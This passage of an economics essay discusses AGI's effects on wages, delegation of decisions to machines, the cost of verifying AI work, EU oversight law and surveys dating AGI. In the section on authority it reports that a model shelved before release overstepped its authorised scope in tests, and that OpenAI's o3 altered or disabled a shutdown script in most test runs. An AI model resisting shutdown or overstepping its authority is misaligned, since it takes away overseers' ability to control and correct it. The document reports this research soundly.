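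Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) lets us put numbers on this doubt. It ranks tasks by the compute that machines need to do them. People can do every task, and machines can do those up to a limit that rises over time. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, so output needs some of each. The table applies the model's formulas to the starting values in the paper's simulations, where machines can do 61% of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. The amounts are in arbitrary units.

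| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 82% or more | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 70% | 46 | 4.97 | 4.44 | 89% |
| All | 46 | 23.50 | 0.50 | 2% |

The wage under full automation equals the wage with no machines, so Restrepo's guarantee holds exactly. But a worker whose wage starts at 1.40 loses nearly two thirds of it on the way to full automation, while output rises.

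Wages collapse well before machines can do everything. When machines can do 82% of tasks, there is just enough capital to do those tasks, and the remaining 18% keep all the workers busy. Beyond that point some workers have to compete with machines, and since all workers are alike in the model, everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns. In the fifth row, by contrast, there is ten times as much capital and 70% of tasks are automated. Machine work is then plentiful, work on the other 30% of tasks is scarce, and the wage more than triples. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

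They simulate four versions of the race. If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both rise at roughly the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while growth settles at 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth case, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but the rest prove hard to automate, so wages collapse and then recover from about the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. The simulations illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast dates, but the fourth shows that wages can collapse without human work losing its value for good.

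Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's assumption that doubling every kind of work doubles output, since some inputs, such as rare earth minerals, may stay fixed. Korinek and Suh's results support this objection. When a fixed resource accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years, although people still have tasks that machines can't do. In their model, however, automating research can restart wage growth after a collapse.

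### How quickly compute becomes cheap enough

Both models assume that machine capacity keeps growing. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this growth is guaranteed. They report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. But algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too. After that, getting more compute means spending proportionally more money.

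They also cite an analysis of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades in some tasks that machines could already do, even if automation costs halved every year. Many jobs involve only a little visual checking, and a system that is expensive to set up will not pay for itself by saving a baker a few minutes a day.

Language models may spread faster because one model serves many tasks. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, reprints a summary of research by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, who find that the price of "intelligence" sold to businesses has fallen roughly a thousandfold. In Restrepo's terms, the cost of replicating some kinds of work is falling quickly, and so is the most that people can earn from it. The price does not measure the cost of replicating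 tasks that models still fail at, which remains infinite.

How workers experience automation depends partly on whether compute or algorithms hold it back. If compute is the constraint, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly and workers move gradually from one task to the next. If algorithms are the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as somebody finds out how, and people's pay can drop suddenly. The worst drop comes when machines learn the last task a worker can do, because until then the worker earned a premium for being scarce. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and capability to limit others.

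### Weak links

Economists who study growth have another reason to expect a slow transition. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to choose the matrix and the hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks weak links. This is the same kind of argument as the claims that payoff judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper and that people will have to check what machines produce.

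Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give this idea a formula. Let σ measure how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even infinite amounts of some tasks leave output finite. If machines could do tasks that make up a share s of today's costs, with infinite productivity and nothing else changing, output would be multiplied by

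(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so at σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that thinking work people could do remotely makes up a third of the economy. If machines took over all of it, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer.

That last figure is low partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already doing them, the number of people doing those tasks would double, and the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. The gain with idle workers also depends heavily on σ, rising from 50% at σ = 0.5 to 238% at σ = 0.75.

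When Jones and Tonetti model automation as speeding up research, which speeds up automation, the result depends on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations no longer describe a real economy once income is infinite, but the result shows how fast growth would be by then.

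The March 2026 draft is marked preliminary, and by July the blogger Bayesian Investor was quoting 13% for 2040 in the same scenario. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's argument but predicts at least 30% by that date, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks.

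The most important assumption for workers is what happens to the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share of income falls to zero, as in Restrepo's model. If people must always do some essential tasks, machine work becomes so abundant that its price falls to zero, and labour's share rises to 100%. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, labour keeps a little under two thirds of income.

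The two extreme predictions about labour's income come from similar models with different assumptions about whether the last few per cent of tasks can be automated. Those tasks may include thinking up hypotheses or choosing between policies. People who do such work well would earn very high wages if machines couldn't do it, but if machines could, they would earn only what the compute needed to replace them costs.

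### Work that people want people to do

People might keep doing some tasks because customers prefer a human, and models differ in how they represent this preference. Restrepo treats it as a matter of cost, so a patient's preference for a human therapist raises the ceiling on the therapist's wage but does not remove the ceiling.

Thompson and colleagues object that no amount of compute could replace an athlete, because people pay to watch human struggle and achievement. They think the economy can still grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other work, so they propose a looser definition of AGI that requires machines to be able to do only that work.

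Their objection is stronger against Restrepo's result on labour's share. In the worked example, machine income rises from $45,000 to $450,000. If the owners of compute always spent 10% of their income on matches, concerts and care that they wanted from people, the amount reaching those workers would rise from $4,500 to $45,000, and labour's share would not fall to zero. Thompson and colleagues point to evidence that richer consumers shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education, all of which people now largely provide. That evidence comes from a world where machines could not provide these services, so it doesn't show what consumers would buy if they could choose between people and machines. Spectators still follow human chess players long after computers overtook them, although few players make a living from the game.

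In Korinek and Suh's model, society as a whole chooses whether to keep work human. They mention priests, judges and lawmakers as "nostalgic jobs" that could remain human even if machines did them equally well or better. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing. In their 20-year scenario, a government that wants the fastest wage growth lets automation run for 14 years and then slows it down. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all of the output it could have had. They also doubt that the protection would last. If machines turned out to be less biased and less erratic than human judges, it would be hard to justify having people decide defendants' cases, and the New York evidence on noise in judges' decisions already supports this argument.

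Jones and Tonetti include professional sport among the tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, along with running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Their model treats every task as essential, so an economy with no professional athletes would produce nothing. This simplification is reasonable for food or electricity but strange for football. If the work that stays human is mostly work the economy could do without, it will not hold back growth, and its workers will not receive all of national income. Their earnings will depend on how much customers choose to spend on their work as those customers get richer.

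### Labour-market evidence in 2026

Recent news about jobs does not yet show which of these models is right. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey announced that his company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools let it work with fewer people. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, argues that such cuts need not mean workers lose overall, because of how automation affects prices and bottlenecks. The fifth row of the wage table shows how workers could gain, since the tasks left to people become scarce and well paid once machines are abundant.

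Job losses in newly automated tasks occur in every model described here, including those in which wages eventually soar. To distinguish between the models, researchers would need to know what happened to the people who left Block. If they moved into work that machines can't do and earned more, that would fit the weak-link account. If they took jobs where machines were also competing and earned less, that would fit the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, though it would not show whether pay would later recover. The company's announcement also gives only its managers' explanation for the cuts, and outsiders can't tell how many would have happened without AI.

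Economy-wide figures cover more people but are little evidence about AI so far. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Labour's share of income was 65% in 1950, 67% in 2000 and 58% in 2023. The share was almost unchanged after half a century of rapid automation, then fell after 2000, mostly before companies had begun using language models. The estimates of automated tasks are also rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic".

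More data over the next few years may help less than expected in predicting how far automation will go. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, the paths with full automation, partial automation and permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years. In the faster one, they diverge within decades. Autor and Thompson (2026) likewise consider it very difficult to know which occupations will thrive, so in *Beyond Job Displacement* they prepare for outcomes ranging from gradual automation to human labour becoming obsolete.

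Narrower markets, such as forecasting, could provide an earlier test of Restrepo's ceiling on wages. Machines now forecast almost as well as the best people, and the price of machine forecasts is known. If clients want only accuracy, superforecasters should not be able to keep charging far more than a machine costs. If clients keep paying that much, they must also want something else, perhaps an explanation they trust or a person who will answer for the result.

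## Who should have the right to decide

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a choice and answer for it. Clients who pay extra for a person who will answer for the result are paying for accountability rather than accuracy. People who hold a decision right often know less than their advisers. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon in the hospital recommends, and a city council may close the schools against the advice of an epidemiologist who understands the disease far better. So even if a machine decides better than a person, that doesn't settle whether the machine should decide.

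Many people still argue straight from ability to authority. The argument needs four premises:

1. Everyone with a stake in the decision agrees on the goal.
2. The better decision-maker will pursue that goal once it has the authority.
3. Other people can check how well it decides.
4. Authority has no value apart from the results it produces.

If all four hold, it is hard to deny that whoever decides better should decide. Sorting letters by postcode comes close, though few of the decisions people argue about do. Senders, recipients and the postal service all want the letter to arrive, a sorting machine does nothing but sort, misdirected letters are eventually discovered, and nobody minds whether a person or a machine reads the postcode.

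### Whose goal the machine serves

Anton Korinek, co-author of one of the wage models in the previous section, describes how machines gain a larger say in decisions. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, sets out four stages:

| Stage | Who does what | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A person decides and the machine computes | Spreadsheets |
| Advisor | The machine recommends and a person approves | Credit scoring, search ranking |
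| Delegated agent | A person sets the objective and the machine decides | Algorithmic trading, pricing of advertisements |
| Autonomous actor | The machine interprets or sets the objective | Possibly the most advanced AI systems, and AGI |

He thinks the world is moving rapidly from advisors to delegated agents, and that economists have barely begun to think about them or about autonomous actors. Evidence that a machine calculates or advises well has little bearing on whether it would be a good autonomous actor, because a system can be excellent at reaching an objective and poor at choosing one.

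Korinek also separates direct alignment, where an AI system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it serves society's. A screening algorithm can do what a recruiter wants and still be biased, and a recommendation engine can maximise engagement while polarising its users. He sees direct alignment as an engineering problem and social alignment as a governance problem, since it involves conflicting interests and harm to outsiders.

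A more capable system can widen the gap between its operator's interests and the public's. Suppose one advertising system earns its operator $5 million a year and costs everyone else $3 million, while a more capable one earns $10 million and costs everyone else $12 million. The operator can correctly say that the more capable system makes better decisions, and the public can correctly object to it, because "better" has no single meaning until somebody settles whose losses count.

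### Staying within the authority given

A capable system may take actions that nobody authorised, even in pursuing a goal that everyone agrees on. OpenAI had planned a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. There is little reason to think that OpenAI held the model back for lack of skill, since its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done best in the simulated repair problems described earlier.

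An example shows why skill can't make up for overstepping instructions. Suppose a finished task is worth $10, and an agent does $1,000 of damage on average each time it oversteps. An agent that finishes 95% of its tasks and oversteps in 1% loses 50 cents per task. An agent that finishes 80% and oversteps in 0.1% earns $7 per task. Someone who compared only how many tasks each agent finished would choose the first, which loses money.

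Older models have behaved similarly. Catalini and colleagues describe tests by Jeremy Schlatter and co-authors in which OpenAI's o3 altered or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs while working through mathematics problems. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 7 in 100. The researchers mainly blame training that rewards finishing the task, and do not infer that the model wants to survive. Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never resisted in follow-up tests, so ability alone doesn't produce the behaviour. The scenarios were constructed, so they don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

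### Formal and real authority

Economists had a theory of delegation long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the superior will approve his proposal without changes, because her own less informed choice would probably be worse.

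In the model, the superior finds out which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their aims agree. If neither of them finds out anything, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the superior can expect

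E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B if she keeps the right to decide, and

e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B if she gives it to the subordinate.

In this example, a hospital director and a head surgeon are choosing new projects, with B = 10 and α = 0.6. The probabilities in the table are invented, but they follow the pattern in the model. When the director gives the surgeon the final decision, the surgeon has more reason to investigate and the director has less.

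| | Director finds out | Surgeon finds out | Surgeon's choice prevails | Value to the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director has time, keeps the right | 50% | 40% | 20% | 6.2 |
| Director has time, gives it up | 20% | 80% | 80% | 5.2 |
| Director is overloaded, keeps the right | 10% | 70% | 63% | 4.8 |
| Director is overloaded, gives it up | 5% | 80% | 80% | 4.9 |

The overloaded director in the third row has the same formal powers as the director in the first, but the surgeon's choice prevails three times as often.

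Aghion and Tirole identify two main benefits of giving up formal authority. The subordinate has more reason to investigate, and the job becomes more attractive, so the superior can offer lower pay. Neither benefit applies to a machine, because a prediction model is just as thorough when someone can overrule it, and it is not paid. The remaining benefit is that the superior has less to attend to, but in the third row most of that saving came without any transfer of formal authority.

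A superior can also let a subordinate act without prior approval and step in afterwards, an arrangement Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. If reversing a decision costs 8, the superior will reverse one that loses her 20 but tolerate one that loses her 3. Contingent delegation suits machine decisions that people can undo, such as refunds or stock orders. It does not protect against irreversible decisions, such as amputations, which need prior approval.

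### How delegation changes the people involved

How well people decide also depends partly on whether the decision is theirs, but the argument from competence treats their ability as fixed. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled this effect in 2020 for an organisation that can assign a decision to a person or to an AI. As Catalini and colleagues summarise the result, workers put less effort into finding relevant information when the AI decides often. The organisation may therefore do best to leave the decision with the person even if the AI predicts better, and may choose not to make the AI more reliable.

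Suppose a bank's AI is right about 85% of loan applications. A loan officer with the final say investigates 40% of them herself, perhaps by ringing the employer, and is right about 95% of those. She follows the AI on the rest. Together they are right 89% of the time. The bank then buys a model that is right 87% of the time, and the officer relaxes and investigates only 10%. The combined figure falls to 87.8%, so the bank makes worse decisions with the better model.

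An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests this can happen in practice. He had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI systems of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with the worse one.

People with limited attention can also end up leaving decisions to machines, as Agrawal and colleagues showed in 2018. In their model, a person has formal authority over many kinds of decision, but the more kinds she supervises, the less well she judges each one. Where she doesn't look, the machine's prediction determines the outcome. Suppose an official is responsible for four kinds of decision, and catching every hidden problem would be worth 10 in the most important kind, 6 in the next, then 3 and 1.

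| Kinds of decision she supervises | Share of hidden problems she catches | Value of the problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| The most important | 90% | 9.0 |
| The top two | 70% | 11.2 |
| The top three | 50% | 9.5 |
| All four | 35% | 7.0 |

She does best to supervise the top two kinds of decision and leave the others to the machine, even though she would make the third kind better than it does. At her present catch rate she would improve the third kind by 2.1, but watching it would worsen her results on the top two by more than that.

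She would leave even more to the machine under more demanding conditions. If the most important kind of decision came up two and a half times as often, its value would rise from 10 to 25. Supervising it alone would then yield 22.5, compared with 21.7 for supervising two kinds, so she would leave the second kind to the machine as well. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in general, people supervise fewer kinds of decision when those that most need their judgement become more common. Perhaps surprisingly, a more complex world can therefore leave machines with more kinds of decision to make.

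Firms can also shift real authority by changing a software setting. Hill notes that thresholds and rules for routing exceptions change who decides in practice. If a bank's software approves any loan that its model rates as at least 95% safe and sends the rest to staff, lowering the threshold to 90% moves decisions from staff to the software without changing anyone's job description.

### What it costs to check a machine

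Somebody who hands over a decision needs a way to tell whether it is going well. Catalini and colleagues build their whole account of AGI on the cost of finding out. In their model, the cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

w · t / S,

where w is the expert's pay, t is the time before a mistake comes to light, and S is the expert's stock of experience. An error in computer code may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment may take years. Firms use a machine if it costs less than a worker, and they verify its work if that costs less than B, the most they are willing to spend on checking. These two conditions produce four zones:

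| | Cheap enough to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone, such as code that tests can check at once | Runaway risk zone, such as long-range business strategy |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone, such as repairing an old house | Pure tacit zone, such as founding a new kind of company |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone, because a firm saves money by using machines there whether or not anyone can check them, and other people bear much of the harm when the machines fail. If agents do 1,000 tasks, people can verify 700, and 10% of the unverified work departs from what people wanted, there are 30 bad results. If agents do 10,000 tasks and people can still verify only 700, there are 930.

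Automation could also reduce people's ability to verify. Experts learn partly by doing routine work when they are young, and machines take over routine work first. In the simplest version of the model, the stock of experience settles at

(time spent on routine work + time spent on deliberate practice) / (rate at which experience fades).

Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and none on practice, and their experience fades at 5% a year, so their stock of experience settles at 10. If experts cost $100 an hour and a firm will spend $500 on a check, it can verify tasks whose errors surface within 50 hours. If machines cut routine work to a tenth of people's time, the stock settles at 2 and the limit falls to 10 hours. People would then have to spend 40% of their time practising to bring the limit back to 50 hours.

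There is some evidence for the loss of junior work. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where firms use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. But fewer junior jobs now do not prove that expertise will decline later. AI may also make practice easier to get, by simulating cases that a trainee would otherwise wait years to see. Catalini and colleagues expect this to help only up to a point, because a machine can learn any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly.

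### Whether verification must stay scarce

The model is theoretical, uses no data, and takes pay, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given. It also assumes that the delay before a mistake comes to light is usually the same whoever made the decision, which weakens the case for keeping people in charge. A human fund manager's bad investment also takes years to show, so long delays make every decision-maker hard to check. They are a reason to prefer people only if there is some other reason to trust people, such as a track record or something to lose.

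The conclusion depends most on the assumption that human verification hardly scales. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, calls the time a person needs to check work "fixed by biology". Catalini and colleagues are less absolute. In their model, better monitoring tools can shorten the delay and training can increase experience, and they accept that some results are much easier to check than to produce. A person can use a mathematical proof from a machine without knowing how the machine found it, provided the proof is correct. The paper does not answer the empirical question of how many valuable tasks resemble proofs and how many resemble business strategy.

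Catalini and colleagues call it an illusion that machines can check machines, because a checker that resembles the system it checks will miss the same errors. They represent the problem with a multiplier, which they assume is much greater than 1 but do not estimate. Two findings reported earlier support their concern. The votes of several AI judges were far from independent, and an automated judge of freelance work was much too lenient with newer models.

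Yet a flawed checker can be worth having. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transactions contain an error. Auditors who examine a tenth of the transactions and catch 90% of the errors they see will find 9. A machine that examines all 1,000 and catches only 30% of the errors will find 30. Hill expects some organisations to catch more errors in this way, as cheap evaluation lets them check every transaction instead of a sample. But if a firm thinks that 10 errors remain when there are 70, it may give the machine five times as many transactions and end up with 350 undetected errors.

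Catalini and colleagues would make firms pay for more of the harm their systems do, through strict liability or compulsory insurance. Firms would then be willing to spend more on checking, which would move some tasks out of the runaway risk zone. The policy would also supply accountability, the half of a decision right that a machine lacks. A machine has no money or reputation to lose, so someone else must answer for its decisions.

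### Having a say

If a machine and a city council would make identical decisions about schools, with identical results, residents who still preferred the council would care about who holds authority for its own sake. They may want someone they can complain to, who has to give reasons and whom they can vote out.

Workplaces show the same preference. Aghion and Tirole point out that employers usually let staff choose their own clothes, hairstyle and life outside work, which has little effect on output but matters a great deal to the staff. They work out which decisions a superior should keep if the only aim is to make the arrangement acceptable to both sides. She should keep a decision if

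B(1 − α) / b(1 − β)

is high enough. The numerator is what she loses when the subordinate gets his way, and the denominator is what he loses when she gets hers. If a nurse loses 10 when the hospital picks her holidays and the hospital loses 2 when she picks them, the ratio is 0.2 and she should probably choose.

The probabilities that either side is well informed cancel out of this expression, because authority makes a difference only when both sides know enough to choose and would choose differently. On this view, competence has no bearing on who should decide. That result holds only if who has authority doesn't affect how hard either side investigates, and the hospital example showed that it can. The result is still a useful corrective, because people who object to machine decisions are often arguing about what they stand to lose rather than who is more accurate.

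A defender of the argument from competence can reply that having a say is itself a result, and so belongs in the welfare function along with other results. This keeps the premise that only results matter. But how good a decision is then depends partly on who makes it, so a test of accuracy can no longer show which decision-maker is better.

### What European law requires

European law protects some of these interests as rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their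 point of view, and contest the decision. These rights do not depend on the machine being less accurate, so an applicant refused by a bank's software can insist on human intervention even if the bank's staff make more mistakes.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection regulators count a human's involvement only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision, so having an employee merely click "approve" is not enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender draws strongly on. The court considered who had what the economists call real authority, as well as who signed the refusal.

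The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates how systems are designed. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many of those used for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

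These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

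Laws like these assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of such algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that, on the available evidence, people are unable to provide that oversight.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong.

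| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time in those cases. This is some of the best evidence for the worry that losing junior work will weaken oversight. The experiment may even overstate how well reviewers do in practice, since they usually see far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens.

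The people who review a machine's decisions also have little time. A bank employee who must approve 400 automated loan decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to spot a missing digit in someone's income, but not to ring an employer and learn something that isn't in the machine's data.

An organisation can fairly easily measure whether a particular reviewer adds anything. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine, and record how many the screeners notice. A bank could do the same by planting known errors among the decisions its staff are asked to approve. If the staff caught 10 out of 100, the bank would know that they had very little real authority over its loans, despite their formal authority.

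## How policy analysis uses the comparison with human judgement

An airport can compare a machine with its screeners, and a bank can compare one with its loan officers, but a government planning for AI has to consider machines in general. Analysts who advise governments often reduce the comparison to the year by which machines will be as good as humans. A minister can then ask what has to be ready by that year. How useful the date is depends on what "as good as humans" meant in the survey that produced it, and on whether the date affects what the minister should do.

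### Surveys that put a date on parity

The longest series of such dates comes from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions tell respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

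AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of its survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2016, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

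AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. The 10% response rate is a problem, as it would be for an election poll. When more than half of a group doesn't answer, the data alone can't show where the group's median lies, because the missing answers could put it anywhere. The organisers of the 2023 round found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

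The wording of the question changes the forecast date far more than the passing of a year or two does. AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labour", defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 round, the even-chance date for this was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. The two dates should be close, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every task in any given occupation. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large.

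The survey's later dates for full automation are more likely to come from what the two questions bring to mind than from the time needed for economic deployment. Someone asked about tasks may picture essays, X-rays and computer code, while someone asked about occupations may picture a nurse or a plumber at work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the common explanation that full automation is later because it requires deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition says only that such machines "could be built". They also report that, even with a single definition, estimates can move by ten to fifteen years depending on whether respondents name the year by which the chance reaches 50% or give the chance of reaching the milestone by a named year.

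The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different threshold in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the April and May 2026 round, AGI meant a commercially available system that could "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system had to do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, compared with human performance in 2025. It could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so a system could count as AGI even if no employer would save money by using it, whereas HLMI must be cheaper than people.

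The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this AGI by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely, so newspapers can easily misread them. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by that 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. By this estimate, experts think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by the late 2050s, rather than by 2050.

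The institute also asked when more than half of its own panel would agree that AGI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of other forecasters' opinions. Such questions are easy to misreport. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after a critic found an error in how it described one. A footnote in the 2026 results describes the AGI threshold as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote is stricter than the main text about which people a machine must beat, but vaguer about the tasks.

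A lower threshold for AGI gives much earlier dates. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, so 22.3% is only 23 people.

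| Who answered, and when | What machines must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Even chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Any occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | Even chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost | Even chance by 2050, if before 2100 |
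| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it exists already |

Policy documents can also mix up the thresholds used in the surveys they quote. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, reposted in 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at around 2040 to 2050. The survey defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were asked about a machine better than all workers at everything. Sarma and colleagues give both definitions but at one point attach the easier one to the AI Impacts survey. A reader who relied on that passage would think that researchers expected a machine as good as the typical worker at most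 jobs in 2047.

In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it to arrive.

### Scales that use people as the yardstick

International organisations have tried to replace a single threshold with a scale. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published indicators that rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem-solving and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, with human-equivalent ability at the top. The first ratings placed the AI of the time at the second or third level on every scale. These ratings are more useful to a school system than a single date for AGI would be, because they show which abilities machines still lack. But the levels are ranks, so a system at level three is not three fifths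 of the way to human ability, and the remaining two levels might take two years or twenty. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a system that surpasses people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires.

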